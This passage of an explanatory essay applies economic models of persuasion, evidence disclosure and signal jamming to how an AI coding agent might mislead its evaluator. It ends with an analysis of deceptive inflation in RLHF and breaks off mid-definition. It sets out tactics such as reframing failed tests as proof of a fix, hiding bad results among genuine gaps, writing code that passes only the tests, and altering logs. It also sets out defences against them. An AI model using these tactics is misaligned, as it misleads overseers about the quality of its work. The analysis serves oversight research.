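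In the running example, an agent that can bind itself to a testing policy gets 60 per cent of its jobs approved, but an agent that can only talk gets none. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) gives a general argument for agents whose preferences don't depend on the truth. Such an agent must do equally well with every message it sends, or it would drop the less successful ones. The evaluator's posteriors average to the prior of 0.3, so at least one message must leave the belief at 0.3 or lower. That is below the pass mark of 0.5, so the agent gets no approvals with that message, and therefore none with the others.

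On the graph of reward against belief, a committed agent can join any two points with a straight line and so reach the concave closure. An agent that only talks can join two points only if they are at the same height. Lipnowski and Ravid prove that this agent's best payoff is the *quasiconcave envelope*, which for a yes-or-no state is the graph with any dips between higher points filled in. With a pass mark, the graph has no dips, so the best payoff from talk alone at a belief of 0.3 is 0, and the agent's whole gain of 60 percentage points comes from commitment.

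The same reasoning limits what a developer can achieve by changing the shape of the grade. A grade equal to the square of the belief rewards full disclosure when test results go straight to the evaluator. But the square also always rises with the belief, so an agent that can only make claims the evaluator cannot check earns no more than it would by staying silent. A convex grade encourages disclosure only if the evaluator has reason to trust what the agent discloses.

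Talk can help an agent with fixed preferences if its reward is lower at the listener's prior belief than at beliefs on either side. In Lipnowski and Ravid's example, a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms, of which exactly one is good, with equal probability. The think tank earns 1 if the first passes, 2 if the second passes and 0 if neither does. The lawmaker won't pass a reform without being at least 75 per cent sure that it is good, so the think tank earns 0 if it stays silent. Honest recommendations would not last, because if the lawmaker trusted them, the think tank would always recommend the second reform. Instead, it recommends the second reform whenever that one is good and a third of the time when it isn't, and otherwise recommends the first. A lawmaker who hears the second reform recommended is then 75 per cent sure that it is good, and passes it half the time. Both recommendations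 now earn 1 on average, so the think tank has no reason to depart from the plan. It is credible because it has weakened the message it would most like to send. If it could commit to a plan in advance, it could average 5/3.

All these results assume an evaluator who understands the agent. Suppose instead that some agents report honestly, that the rest call every job sound, and that the evaluator can't tell them apart. If the evaluator thinks a share $h$ of agents are honest, their belief after hearing that a job is sound is

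$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7(1-h)}$$

This reaches 0.5 when $h$ is 4/7. If the evaluator is right about that share, they approve 60 per cent of all jobs, as they would under the best committed policy, because the honest agents' admissions make everyone's claims believable. If no agent is honest but the evaluator still believes that 4/7 of them are, the evaluator approves every job.

### Comparing several things at once

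An agent can be credible when it compares two pieces of its work, even if the evaluator would not believe its claims about a single piece. Suppose it has written two alternative repairs, each independently sound with probability 0.3, and earns 1 if the evaluator approves either of them. If it says nothing, the evaluator rejects both. If it names the better one, choosing at random when they are equally good, the named repair is unsound only when both are, which has probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The evaluator is therefore 51 per cent sure that the named repair is sound, and approves it. Their belief in the other repair falls to 0.09, so the two beliefs still average 0.3. The agent has no reason to lie, because it earns the same whichever repair it names.

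Chakraborty and Harbaugh showed, in *Clearly Biased Experts* (2008) and a 2010 article on the same theme, that in general an expert whose bias is known to everyone can still speak credibly about how several qualities compare, because praising one means conceding something about another. Lipnowski and Ravid apply the idea to a seller with several products that look alike to the buyer, and find that nothing the seller can say works better than naming the best one. If there are two products, and their values and the value of the buyer's alternative are all uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, naming the best one raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and the buyer gains too.

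The agent's incentive to compare two qualities depends on how the evaluator combines them into a grade. Suppose the evaluator judges a program on speed and security, each satisfactory with probability 0.3. If the agent says which quality is stronger, the evaluator's belief rises to 0.51 for that quality and falls to 0.09 for the other. If the grade is the higher belief, it rises from 0.3 to 0.51. If the grade is the sum, it stays at 0.6, and if it is the lower belief, it falls from 0.3 to 0.09. Chakraborty and Harbaugh find more generally that the expert benefits from talking when its preferences are quasiconvex, as with the higher belief, and prefers silence when they are quasiconcave, as with the lower. An evaluator who grades software by its weakest part, which is often sensible, therefore discourages the agent from saying which part that is.

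Comparisons can also become distorted when the options look different from the start. Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013), in *Pandering to Persuade*, study an adviser who agrees with the decision-maker about which project is better but, unlike the decision-maker, gets nothing if neither goes ahead. Suppose the first project is worth 1 or 7 and the second 4 or 6, with equal probabilities, so the second is better on average (5 against 4). If the adviser honestly recommends the better project, the first is always worth 7 when recommended, while the second is worth only 5 on average when recommended. If doing nothing is worth between 5 and 7 to the decision-maker, they will accept a recommendation of the first project and refuse a recommendation of the second.

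The adviser responds by sometimes recommending the first project when it is worth 1 and the second is worth 4, even though both sides would then prefer the second. This makes the adviser's recommendations of the second project more convincing when it does make them, and the decision-maker accepts them one time in four. If doing nothing is worth more than 5.5, no recommendation succeeds. A coding agent in the same position would favour whichever kind of repair sounds best when recommended, even if its developer had given it the right preferences between repairs.

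### Explaining data the evaluator has already seen

Suppose the agent and the evaluator both see ten runs of a test, four failures followed by six passes. The evaluator first thinks the program passes 60 per cent of the time, which gives this exact sequence a probability of $0.4^4 \times 0.6^6$, or about 0.0012. The agent then suggests that the fault was fixed after run four. If the program always failed before the fix and always passes after it, the sequence has probability 1. An evaluator who prefers the explanation that fits better will raise the probability they give to the next run passing from 60 to 100 per cent.

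*Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) builds a theory on this rule. The persuader can't alter or hide the data and can only offer an account of how the data arose. The receiver compares this account with their own default account, adopts whichever makes the data more probable, and updates by Bayes' rule as if that account were true.

The agent's explanation might be correct, since faults do get fixed, but the agent chose it after seeing the results. Had runs 1, 2, 3 and 7 failed instead, the agent could have placed the fix after run 7. With a pass rate of 3/7 before the fix and 100 per cent after it, that sequence has probability 0.008, which is still seven times its probability under a constant pass rate of 60 per cent.

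Choosing pass rates to match the data exaggerates the fit of both explanations. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's version, the receiver has a prior over the unknown rate and judges each explanation by the probability of the data under it, averaged over that prior. If every pass rate is equally likely beforehand, the original ten runs have probability 0.0004 under a constant rate and 0.029 under a change after run four. The forecast chances that the next run passes are 58 and 88 per cent respectively. In their own example, an entrepreneur has two failures followed by three successes. An investor who accepts that "this time is different" raises the forecast chance that the next venture succeeds from 57 to 80 per cent, even if the success rate never changed.

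### Why the beliefs no longer average to the prior

A better-fitting explanation makes the data less surprising, and unsurprising data shouldn't change a belief much. This puts a limit on framing. Under any account, the evaluator's belief that a job is sound is

$$\frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{sound}) \times P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{data})}$$

The probability of the data given a state can't exceed 1, and the evaluator will keep the default account unless the new one makes $P(\text{data})$ at least as high. By Bayes' rule, the evaluator's belief in a state therefore can't exceed its prior divided by the probability of the data under the default account. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that if the evaluator is open to every possible account, the persuader can produce any set of beliefs that stays within this limit for every state.

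Even within this limit, framing can change the evaluator's belief a lot. In the running example, 59 per cent of jobs fail the imperfect tests. A failure should lower the belief that the job is sound to 0.05, but framing can raise it to 0.3/0.59, or 0.51. The agent could say that the test checks for the old behaviour, which every correct repair changes. Suppose that under this account all sound jobs fail, along with 42 per cent of unsound ones. The probability of a failure is then 0.594, so this account fits the failure slightly better than the default one does. The evaluator's belief after a failure is 0.505, and it approves the job because the job failed.

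After a pass, the agent would win approval anyway, but it could still propose that sound jobs always pass, which would raise the belief from 0.66 to 0.73. The agent now gets every job approved, and the evaluator's average belief is 0.60, twice the prior. Either account would hurt the agent if the evaluator applied it to every result. An evaluator who believed that every sound job fails the test, for example, would be certain after a pass that the job was unsound. The agent avoids this by offering that account only after a failure. Beliefs average to the prior when the evaluator interprets every result in the same, correct way, but here the interpretation changes with the result.

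The gain comes from the evaluator being wrong about how the agent behaves. The evaluator assumes the agent would have given the same explanation whatever the tests had shown. A grade equal to the evaluator's belief would therefore double too.

An evaluator who can't make sense of a log at all may be better off hearing a slanted explanation than refusing to listen. In the *Online Appendix* to their paper, Schwartzstein and Sunderam split the effect of persuasion into the value of replacing the receiver's default account with the true one and the harm of moving from the true account to the persuader's. For this evaluator, the value may exceed the harm.

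### What limits framing

The most direct protection is to agree before the tests run on a single interpretation of what each result will mean. If that interpretation is accurate and the evaluator keeps to it, the evaluator's beliefs again average to the prior. Requiring the agent to give its interpretations before the tests isn't enough, because it could give more than one. In Aina's *Tailored Stories*, the persuader doesn't know what the receiver will observe but may supply several interpretations in advance. An agent could likewise offer both of the accounts above before testing began. The evaluator would find the first more plausible after a failure and the second after a pass, so they would fit the interpretation to the result themselves.

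More data helps the evaluator only if it is hard to reinterpret. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that enough unambiguous data rules out any given false belief, while enough ambiguous data lets the persuader induce any belief that the unambiguous data hasn't excluded. A long, noisy log is improbable under any account that includes chance, even the true one, so a persuader can easily find another account that fits the log better.

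Results that arrive after the agent has given its explanation are more useful. If the fault in the ten-run example is fixed, every later run should pass. If the pass rate is still 60 per cent, five more runs will include a failure 92 per cent of the time. But the evaluator loses this protection if the agent can revise its explanation, perhaps by announcing a new fault. Schwartzstein and Sunderam give a similar example, *Good to Great*, a 2001 business book that selected 11 companies for their exceptional share returns and then explained what had transformed them. At the time, a transformation fitted the returns eight times as well as a constant average. After nearly 20 more years of data it fitted 25 per cent worse, yet the book was still a bestseller.

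Rival explanations prevent exaggeration, but they can also stop the evaluator from learning anything from the tests. After a failed test, a critic who wants the job rejected can reply that every job, sound or not, would have failed. This explanation gives the failure a probability of 1, so no other explanation can fit the result better, and the belief stays at 0.3. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that when two persuaders want to move the belief in opposite directions and the receiver is open to any explanation, the prior is the only equilibrium belief. The evaluator in the example would therefore reject everything and do no better than if nobody had run the tests.

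A critic who wants the evaluator to hold the right belief can sometimes do better with a false account than with the true one. The true account gives the failure a probability of 0.59, and the agent can offer an account that gives it a higher one. Suppose the critic instead claims that every unsound job fails and so does one sound job in eight. This is false, but it leaves the belief at the correct 0.05 and gives the failure a probability of 0.74. The agent's best reply can then raise the belief only to 0.41, which is too low for approval. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find the same pattern with their entrepreneur. A persuader competing with the true account can push the forecast to 99 per cent, but only to 76 per cent against someone who chooses the best-fitting account that leads to the correct belief.

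### Experiments on people

Barron and Fries's *Narrative Persuasion* (2024) tested the theory with a task much like the ten-run example. People acting as investors saw ten years of a company's successes and failures and estimated its current chance of success. They knew that the company had changed its chief executive once and that its success rate had changed at the same time. An adviser sent each investor a date for the change and a success rate for the years before and after it. Some advisers earned more if the investor's estimate was high, some if it was low, and some if it was accurate. Investors knew that all three types existed, but not which type their adviser was.

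Investors' estimates moved towards what their advisers wanted, even when everyone knew that the adviser had seen only the same ten years of data as the investors. An investor who reasoned strategically would learn nothing from such an adviser. As the theory predicts, advisers who wanted high estimates exaggerated the current success rate and understated the earlier one so that their story would fit the data.

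To isolate the effect of fit, Barron and Fries added a computer adviser that always gave the true current rate, and varied only the rest of its story. When that story fitted well, investors were 7.8 percentage points less likely to choose the human adviser's message. This is clear evidence that fit matters, but the effect is much weaker than the theory's rule that investors always choose the better-fitting account. In one round the computer gave the exact truth, and investors still chose the human's account 49 per cent of the time, though that figure includes the third of human advisers who were paid to help. Self-interested advisers also biased their claims less when the rival story fitted better, but only by about five percentage points between the worst and best possible fit.

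Barron and Fries then tried three ways of protecting investors, including revealing the adviser's incentives and having investors form their own view of the data before hearing from the adviser. None brought the average investor closer to the truth. Forming a view first is a weaker protection than agreeing on an interpretation before the data exist, because the investors had already seen the results and were free to change their minds.

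People don't judge explanations only by how well they fit the data. In *Choosing Between Causal Interpretations*, Ambuehl and Thysen (2024) gave subjects conflicting causal explanations of the same data. The three main responses were to follow the explanation that promised the most, to choose cautiously, and to assess the fit. In a later draft, Ambuehl and Thysen report that many subjects considered the worst that could happen under each explanation, contrary to theories in which people adopt the most hopeful one. An agent graded by a cautious evaluator would do better to make rejecting its work look risky than to make the work look excellent.

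Misleading explanations don't require a motive either. Charles and Kendall (2025) asked people to study a dataset and advise later participants. Many mistook correlation for causation, and both they and the people who took their advice made systematic errors.

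## Withholding evidence that could be checked

A coding agent that has tested its repair has results that the evaluator could check. It can choose which results to show, but it cannot forge any. Suppose a conclusive test tells the agent whether each repair in the running example is sound. The agent shows every pass, because a pass earns approval. Only unsound repairs then arrive without a pass, so the evaluator rejects them. The agent gets 30 per cent of its repairs approved, as it would under full disclosure.

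The same agent would get 60 per cent of jobs approved if it could commit to a less informative test, and none if it could only make claims that can't be checked. Titova and Zhang, cited by Arieli and Stewart, show that an agent whose preferences don't depend on the truth can match its committed payoff by withholding only if some optimal policy involves no randomising and the agent would not gain by revealing the truth in full. The 60 per cent policy passes some unsound jobs and fails others at random, so withholding can't reproduce it.

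### Why silence unravels

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller of boxes that hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box and may print any true statement on it or leave it unlabelled. Buyers who read "at least six apples" should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have earned more by printing "at least seven". By the same reasoning, they should conclude that an unlabelled box is empty.

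The argument also works in rounds. Suppose a job's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the grade is the quality the evaluator expects. If the evaluator took silence to mean average work and graded it 0.5, the agent would disclose any work better than that. The undisclosed work would then average 0.25, so the evaluator would lower the grade for silence to 0.25, and the agent would also disclose work between 0.25 and 0.5. The grade for silence would next fall to 0.125, and this process, which economists call *unravelling*, would continue until only the worst possible work stayed hidden.

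Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same conclusion for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. He can conceal any of them but can't misreport them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything.

Unravelling needs several conditions, and small departures from them matter. The evaluator must know that the agent has evidence and be able to tell when some of it is missing. Disclosure must carry no penalty. If disclosing lowers the agent's grade by 0.05, the agent hides the worst tenth of its work, because work of quality 0.1 earns 0.05 whether or not the agent discloses it. The agent must also be unable to forge evidence, since forgeable evidence is only cheap talk. The evaluator must assume the worst when the agent discloses nothing.

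Unravelling also requires the grade to keep rising with the evaluator's belief, as the price does in Grossman's model. Suppose instead that the evaluator approves any job with an expected quality of at least 0.4. If the agent never discloses anything, the expected quality is always 0.5, so the evaluator approves every job, including the 40 per cent whose quality is below 0.4. An agent with excellent work has no reason to disclose it, because it can't do better than approval, so the unravelling never starts. The evaluator has reasoned correctly, and the agent gains because the grade is all or nothing.

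### When the agent may have nothing to show

An agent may report no test results because its tests crashed or because nobody asked it to run any. Hart, Kremer and Perry (2015), in *Evidence Games*, credit Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988) with the first models in which the evaluator can't be sure that the agent has evidence. In these models, the agent discloses only evidence that is better than some cut-off, and otherwise pretends to have none.

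Suppose quality is again uniform between 0 and 1, the grade equals expected quality, and the agent has conclusive evidence with probability $p$, whatever the quality. Let $c$ be the cut-off. Silence comes from two groups of jobs. A share $1-p$ has no evidence and is worth 1/2 on average, and a share $pc$ has evidence that the agent hides and is worth $c/2$ on average. At the cut-off, the agent must be indifferent between disclosing, which earns $c$, and staying silent, so the average quality of silent jobs must equal $c$:

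$$\frac{(1-p)\cdot\frac{1}{2} + pc\cdot\frac{c}{2}}{(1-p) + pc} = c$$

Multiplying out gives

$$pc^2 + 2(1-p)c - (1-p) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c = \frac{\sqrt{1-p}}{1+\sqrt{1-p}}$$

If the agent has evidence three times in four, $\sqrt{1-p}$ is 1/2 and the cut-off is 1/3. The agent stays silent on half of its jobs. It has no evidence for half of those, and for the other half it has evidence that the job's quality is below 1/3. The evaluator is right to grade all the silent jobs 1/3.

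Hiding bad evidence moves reward from jobs that have no evidence to jobs where the evidence is bad. Work worth 0.1 gets 0.33 when the agent hides the evidence, and work with no evidence, worth 0.5 on average, also gets 0.33. This agent's average grade stays at 0.5 because the evaluator is right on average.

An evaluator who values a job at 0.5 when the agent shows no evidence assumes that the agent never hides any. The agent then hides all evidence that a job is worth less than 0.5. Jobs for which it shows no evidence are worth 0.35 on average but get a grade of 0.5, and the agent's average grade over all jobs rises to 0.594. Because the grade is linear in the evaluator's belief, the whole gain comes from the evaluator's mistake about the agent's behaviour.

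| Chance that the agent has evidence | Cut-off when the evaluator reads silence correctly | Average grade when the evaluator reads silence as 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 0.563 |
| 75% | 0.33 | 0.594 |
| 90% | 0.24 | 0.613 |
| 99% | 0.09 | 0.624 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.625 |

The cut-off falls to zero as evidence becomes certain, but slowly, because it depends on the square root of the chance that evidence is missing. Even if evidence is missing for only one job in a hundred, the agent can hide the worst 9 per cent of its results among the genuine gaps. The figures in the last column rise as evidence becomes more certain. More evidence helps an evaluator who knows that missing evidence may have been withheld, but it gives the agent more to hide from one who doesn't.

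### How people read silence

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested unravelling in the laboratory and found that people are not suspicious enough of silence. Their 324 subjects played 45 rounds in pairs, changing partners each time. A computer drew a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and showed it to the sender, who could either report it truthfully or say nothing. The receiver then guessed the number, in steps of a half. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses and senders earned more for high ones. In theory, senders report every number above 1 and receivers guess 1 when they hear nothing.

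Senders reported 4s and 5s more than 90 per cent of the time and 3s about 80 per cent, but they reported 2s only 42 to 50 per cent of the time, depending on the version of the experiment, and 1s about 11 per cent. Hiding a 2 was sensible because, in the versions without feedback, receivers who were told no number guessed about 2.3 on average, while the true average of the hidden numbers was about 1.8.

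Jin and colleagues varied whether subjects learned the outcome of each round, including the true number, and whether they kept one role or switched roles. The table gives the averages for rounds in which the sender said nothing.

| Version | Hidden number, rounds 1–15 | Guess, rounds 1–15 | Hidden number, rounds 31–45 | Guess, rounds 31–45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback, fixed roles | 1.81 | 2.33 | 1.59 | 2.18 |
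| No feedback, changing roles | 1.88 | 2.46 | 1.67 | 2.09 |
| Feedback, changing roles | 1.90 | 2.19 | 1.46 | 1.50 |

When receivers got feedback after every round, their guesses were almost exactly right by the end, and senders had begun to disclose more. Receivers without this feedback were still guessing too high after 45 rounds.

Weaker remedies, such as multiplying the payment by ten, did not improve receivers' guesses in the experiments by Jin and colleagues. Guesses also did not improve when subjects saw how often senders in their session had reported each number, although that was enough information to work out the average hidden number. Playing the sender did not solve the problem either. Subjects who switched roles predicted receivers' guesses fairly well and hid low numbers accordingly, but as receivers they underestimated how often senders reported 2s and 3s. A receiver who thinks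 senders often hide 3s will guess too high when a sender reports nothing.

People also varied widely around this average. When Jin and colleagues estimated how naive each receiver was, most either interpreted silence almost correctly or came close to treating all five numbers as equally likely. An agent that withheld evidence from a similar mix of graders would gain mostly from the naive ones.

The feedback that worked was immediate, individual and repeated. Jin and colleagues doubt that buyers get anything like it about how clean a restaurant's kitchen is, and people who grade AI systems often lack such feedback. Graders may never learn whether the program they approved was sound, so they have little chance to find out what a missing test result usually means.

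### Whether to commit to a rule for silence

An evaluator could commit in advance to a grade for silence. The harshest grade, 0, makes an agent with evidence always disclose it. But if evidence is missing one time in four, the evaluator also gives 0 to those jobs, which are worth 0.5 on average, and its error, measured as the average squared gap between grade and quality, is 0.083. The error is 0.052 for an evaluator who naively grades silence 1/2, and 0.037 for one who grades it 1/3.

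No other grade for silence does better. If the evaluator commits to a grade $s$ for silence and grades disclosed work at its true quality, the agent hides everything below $s$ and the error is

$$(1-p)\left[\frac{1}{12} + \left(s-\frac{1}{2}\right)^2\right] + \frac{p s^3}{3}$$

The first term covers jobs without evidence, and the second covers jobs whose evidence the agent hides. Setting the derivative to zero gives $ps^2 + 2(1-p)s - (1-p) = 0$, which is the equation for the cut-off. The best rule to commit to is therefore the one an evaluator would follow anyway if they interpreted silence correctly.

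Hart and colleagues (2017) prove that in what they call an *evidence game*, the evaluator gets the same outcome whether it commits to a grading rule in advance or waits for the evidence and then gives the grade that seems right.

Their example is a dean who wants to pay a professor what the professor is worth. Half of all professors have no evidence about their worth and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have good evidence, such as an accepted paper, and are worth 90. The last quarter have bad evidence, such as a rejection, and are worth 30. If the dean doesn't commit to a pay rule in advance, professors with good evidence show it and get 90. The others show nothing and get 50, their average worth.

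To make professors reveal bad evidence, the dean would have to pay at least as much for it as for silence. But these professors are worth less than those with no evidence. Whenever the dean pays more for bad evidence than for silence, lowering the salary for bad evidence or raising the one for silence brings at least one of them closer to what it should be. The dean therefore does best to pay both groups the same salary, 50. The general proof applies this argument to each group of agents that sends the same message. Within such a group, the agents hiding something are worth less than the one they imitate, so the evaluator can't gain by separating them.

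The theorem has several conditions, and Hart and colleagues show by example that it can fail if any one of them is dropped:

- The agent can always reveal everything it has, and partial disclosures are nested. If an agent can pass for a second type of agent, and that type can pass for a third, the first can pass for the third as well.
- Every agent wants the highest reward it can get, whatever its evidence.
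- For any mix of agents, the evaluator's payoff is a smooth function of the reward with a single peak.
- The truth has a slight advantage. An agent that would earn the same either way reveals everything, and there is a tiny chance that any agent does so by accident.

An agent trained to maximise its grade meets the condition on preferences. If that condition fails, commitment can help. Suppose a professor is equally likely to have no evidence and be worth 60, or to have bad evidence and be worth 30. Professors with bad evidence want a salary close to 50, because a higher one brings unwelcome duties. The dean can promise to pay 75 to professors who stay silent and 30 to those who reveal bad evidence. Professors with bad evidence will then reveal it, since 30 is closer to 50 than 75 is. The promise has to be binding, because once a professor has stayed silent, the dean would rather pay 60.

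The slight advantage for the truth is harder to take for granted in an AI system. It serves to exclude outcomes in which the evaluator also distrusts good evidence. If the dean suspects that anyone who shows an acceptance letter is hiding a rejection, every professor may do best by showing nothing. A developer could create the advantage with a small bonus for complete disclosure, which is how Hart and colleagues model it in part of their proof. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) justifies the outcome that this advantage selects without assuming that agents prefer the truth. It shows that, apart from special cases, only this outcome remains after ruling out equilibria in which a group of agents with different evidence could all gain by changing their messages together.

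### When people dislike hiding things

The theorem did not hold in an experiment that Osun and Ozbay (2025) report in *Evidence Games: Lying Aversion and Commitment*. One participant had evidence about the quality of their own work and could show all, some or none of it to another participant, who set their pay. When the person setting the pay could commit in advance to a payment for each possible disclosure, including none, they judged the work more accurately, and the person with the evidence earned more overall.

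Osun and Ozbay show that an aversion to lying can explain the difference. Some people will reveal bad evidence even if it costs them money, and an evaluator who can commit can take advantage of this. Suppose that in the dean's original problem, professors with bad evidence would give up as much as 10 in salary to avoid hiding it. Without commitment, the dean would pay 30 for bad evidence and 50 for silence, and the professors would still hide the evidence because revealing it would lose them 20. If the dean can commit to paying 43.3 for bad evidence and 53.3 for silence, they would lose only 10, so they reveal it. The average squared error falls from 150 to 67, but the average salary stays at 60. The example therefore explains the evaluators' greater accuracy in the experiment, but not the higher pay.

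Evaluators can also use people's aversion to lying by asking for explicit answers. *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (2026) compares games that differ only in whether players' choices are labeled neutrally or as explicit reports, which makes misreporting a lie. Players who dislike lying have an additional reason to be truthful when their choices are reports. A form that asks "Did any test fail?" may therefore get more information from a person than one that invites them to attach their test results. Whether this also works on a trained model depends on what training has taught it about false statements, and a reward based only on the grade gives it no reason to avoid them.

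### What a disclosure rule for an AI agent needs

If evaluators judge an agent too favorably when it withholds evidence, a developer can require the agent to disclose all the evidence it has. Jin and colleagues think mandatory disclosure may be necessary where people get no quick feedback, though they also point to growing evidence that it isn't always enough.

Mandatory disclosure can discourage the agent from looking for evidence, a possibility that Jin and colleagues trace to work by Matthews and Postlewaite in 1985. In the example where the agent has evidence three times in four, an untested job earns 1/3 under voluntary disclosure. A tested job earns 5/9 on average because the agent can hide a bad result, so the agent wants to run the tests. Under a mandatory rule that the agent always obeys, the grader can infer from silence that there is no evidence, so an untested job earns 1/2. A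 tested job also earns 1/2 on average, so the agent will skip the tests if they take any time or effort, and the developer has to require the tests as well as the results.

Enforcing the rule requires a record that the agent doesn't write. If the software that runs the agent's commands logs each command and its output, and the agent can't edit the log or switch it off, the agent can't forge a result or deny that it ran a test. The log must also have very few gaps, since if it goes missing even one time in a hundred, the agent can hide 9 per cent of its results. Even a perfect log records only what the agent did, so it won't reveal a fault that the agent noticed while reading the code but ran no test to expose.

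The evaluator also needs to know what evidence exists. Suppose the agent runs the imperfect tests from the running example five times, with independent results, and shows a single pass. The pass is genuine, and an evaluator who thinks there was only one run will be 66 per cent sure that the job is sound. But two thirds of unsound jobs pass at least once in five runs, so the correct figure is 39 per cent. Telling the evaluator how many runs there were would solve this problem. They could then assume that the four missing results were failures, which would lower their belief to less than 0.1 per cent, so an agent with better results would have to show them. Knowing the number of runs meets Milgrom's condition that the buyer can detect any withholding. That condition is easier to meet for test runs, which a program can count, than for everything that might be relevant to a repair.

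Finally, the grader has to be able to understand what the agent discloses. Grossman limits the unravelling argument to facts that are easy to communicate and check, such as the weight of a diamond. A doctor who has contributed to the study of ulcers could in principle explain that contribution to a patient, but the patient might need four years of medical training to understand it. A complete log of a long software task can be just as useless to a grader who has ten minutes, and the agent can make the log even longer.

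When the evidence is too hard to explain, Grossman's alternative is a warranty. Buyers can't easily judge how well a car is built, but they can see whether it breaks down. If a seller offers less than a full warranty, buyers should infer that the car is bad. Similarly, a developer could take back a coding agent's reward if the program later fails. The evaluator would not need to understand the log, but the developer would have to wait for any failure and be able to trace it to the agent's work.

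## Improving the evidence instead of the work

A coding agent can raise its test score without improving its code, for example by writing special cases for the inputs the tests use. In this kind of signal jamming, the evaluator sees every result and every result is genuine, but a pass is no longer good evidence that the code works on other inputs. An agent in RLHF can do something similar by changing what its commands print to the log that the evaluator reads.

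### Effort that fools nobody

The standard model of signal jamming is Holmström's (1999) account of career concerns, in which a manager works hard in order to look talented. Adapted to a graded agent, it starts with a score:

$$X = \theta + a + \varepsilon$$

Here $\theta$ is the agent's ability, $a$ is effort that the evaluator can't see, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The agent's reward is the evaluator's estimate of its ability, minus an effort cost of $a^2/2$. The evaluator starts from the average ability $m$, subtracts the effort $\hat{a}$ that they expect, and moves part of the way towards what the score then suggests:

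$$\text{estimate} = m + w\,(X - \hat{a} - m)$$

If ability and noise have the same variance, the weight $w$ is 0.5, so each extra unit of effort raises the estimate by 0.5. The agent adds effort until its marginal cost reaches 0.5. With this cost function, that happens at $a = 0.5$, whatever the evaluator expects.

If the evaluator expects an effort of 0.5 and the agent makes it, the evaluator subtracts 0.5 and estimates the agent's ability correctly on average. The agent loses 0.125 by making the effort and gains nothing. If it made no effort, the evaluator would still subtract 0.5 and would underestimate its ability by 0.25, a larger loss for the agent. If the evaluator expects no effort but the agent makes an effort of 0.5, the evaluator overestimates its ability by 0.25, and the agent's net gain is 0.125.

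The reward is linear in the evaluator's belief, so an agent can't raise its average grade if the evaluator understands its behaviour. In the model, the agent may still jam the signal, because the evaluator can only work out what effort to expect and can't tell when the agent departs from it. In Bayesian persuasion, by contrast, the evaluator sees the agent's policy and adjusts when it changes. If the agent could prove that it had made no effort, it would save the 0.125 and the evaluator would be just as well informed.

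Holmström's manager does real work, which the employer values. A coding agent might also do real work, such as handling a difficult case properly, or it might write code that works only on the tests. If both raise the score by the same amount, the agent will choose whichever is easier.

### When a better test makes things worse

Liang shows in a two-period version of the model that effort falls when the signal is noisier and rises when the agent's ability is more uncertain. Making a test more accurate therefore also encourages manipulation, because the evaluator relies more on the score. If the noise variance falls to a third of its former value, the weight on the score rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and so does the agent's effort. The wasted cost more than doubles, to 0.28, and an evaluator who expects no effort now overestimates the agent by 0.56.

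Evidence that the agent can't influence has the opposite effect. Liang considers a firm that separately observes a second signal of the worker's ability. If that signal is as noisy as the original score, the weight on the score falls from a half to a third, the waste falls to 0.056, and the firm knows more about the worker's ability.

Repetition helps only if the agent's ability stays the same. *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrects some of the mathematics in Holmström's repeated version but leaves its qualitative results unchanged. A unit of effort raises the next estimate by the weight on the latest score, and that weight shrinks as scores accumulate. With the original numbers, an agent that cares only about its next grade exerts effort of 1/2 on its first job, 1/3 on its second and 1/11 on its tenth.

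If ability keeps changing, old scores go out of date and the evaluator must keep relying on new ones. If the change between jobs is random, with half the variance of the noise, the weight on each new score can stay at 0.5 indefinitely. An agent that also values later grades, discounting each by 10 per cent relative to the one before, would then make an effort of 0.91 on every job, because part of each raised estimate carries over to later ones. A model in training changes with every update, so its evaluators are closer to this case than to the one in which effort fades.

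The evaluator can be wrong about ability instead of effort. *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning* (2025) studies an evaluator who is certain of the wrong average ability but is still learning how productive effort is. Such an evaluator tends to attribute surprisingly good scores to effort. In the simple model above, a wrong starting estimate of ability would shift the grade but wouldn't change the agent's effort, because the evaluator would still give the score the same weight.

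### What RLHF learns from an incomplete log

Lang and colleagues model an agent that sees the full sequence of events $s$ and a human who sees only part of it, $O(s)$. Several sequences can produce the same observation, so the human forms a belief about which one occurred. These beliefs make up a *belief matrix* $B$, with a row for each possible observation and a column for each possible sequence. The entry $B(s \mid o)$ is the probability that the human gives to sequence $s$ after observing $o$. The model doesn't require these probabilities to be accurate or to follow Bayes' rule.

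The true value of a sequence is its return $G(s)$, the total reward that the human would assign if they saw everything. What they assign instead is an average over everything that might have happened:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\,G(s')$$

When the human compares two pieces of behaviour, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability of each choice, with these averages as the scores. Standard RLHF assumes that the human saw everything, so it infers the score differences from the choice probabilities and recovers $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of $G$, apart from a constant that doesn't affect training. Even unlimited comparisons wouldn't correct this. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model, but they have the same problem because they fit the same choices.

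Training then searches for the policy with the highest average $G_{\text{obs}}$, which Lang and colleagues write as $J_{\text{obs}}$. The human would want the policy with the highest average $G$, written $J$.

### Two kinds of error

The human *overestimates* a sequence when $G_{\text{obs}}$ is above $G$ and *underestimates* it when $G_{\text{obs}}$ is below $G$. Let $E^+$ be a policy's average overestimation, counting zero for sequences that the human doesn't overestimate, and let $E^-$ be its average underestimation, counted in the same way. Lang and colleagues use these to define two failures, each relative to a reference policy:

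- *Deceptive inflation*: the policy has a higher $E^+$ than the reference policy and looks better to the human (a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$).
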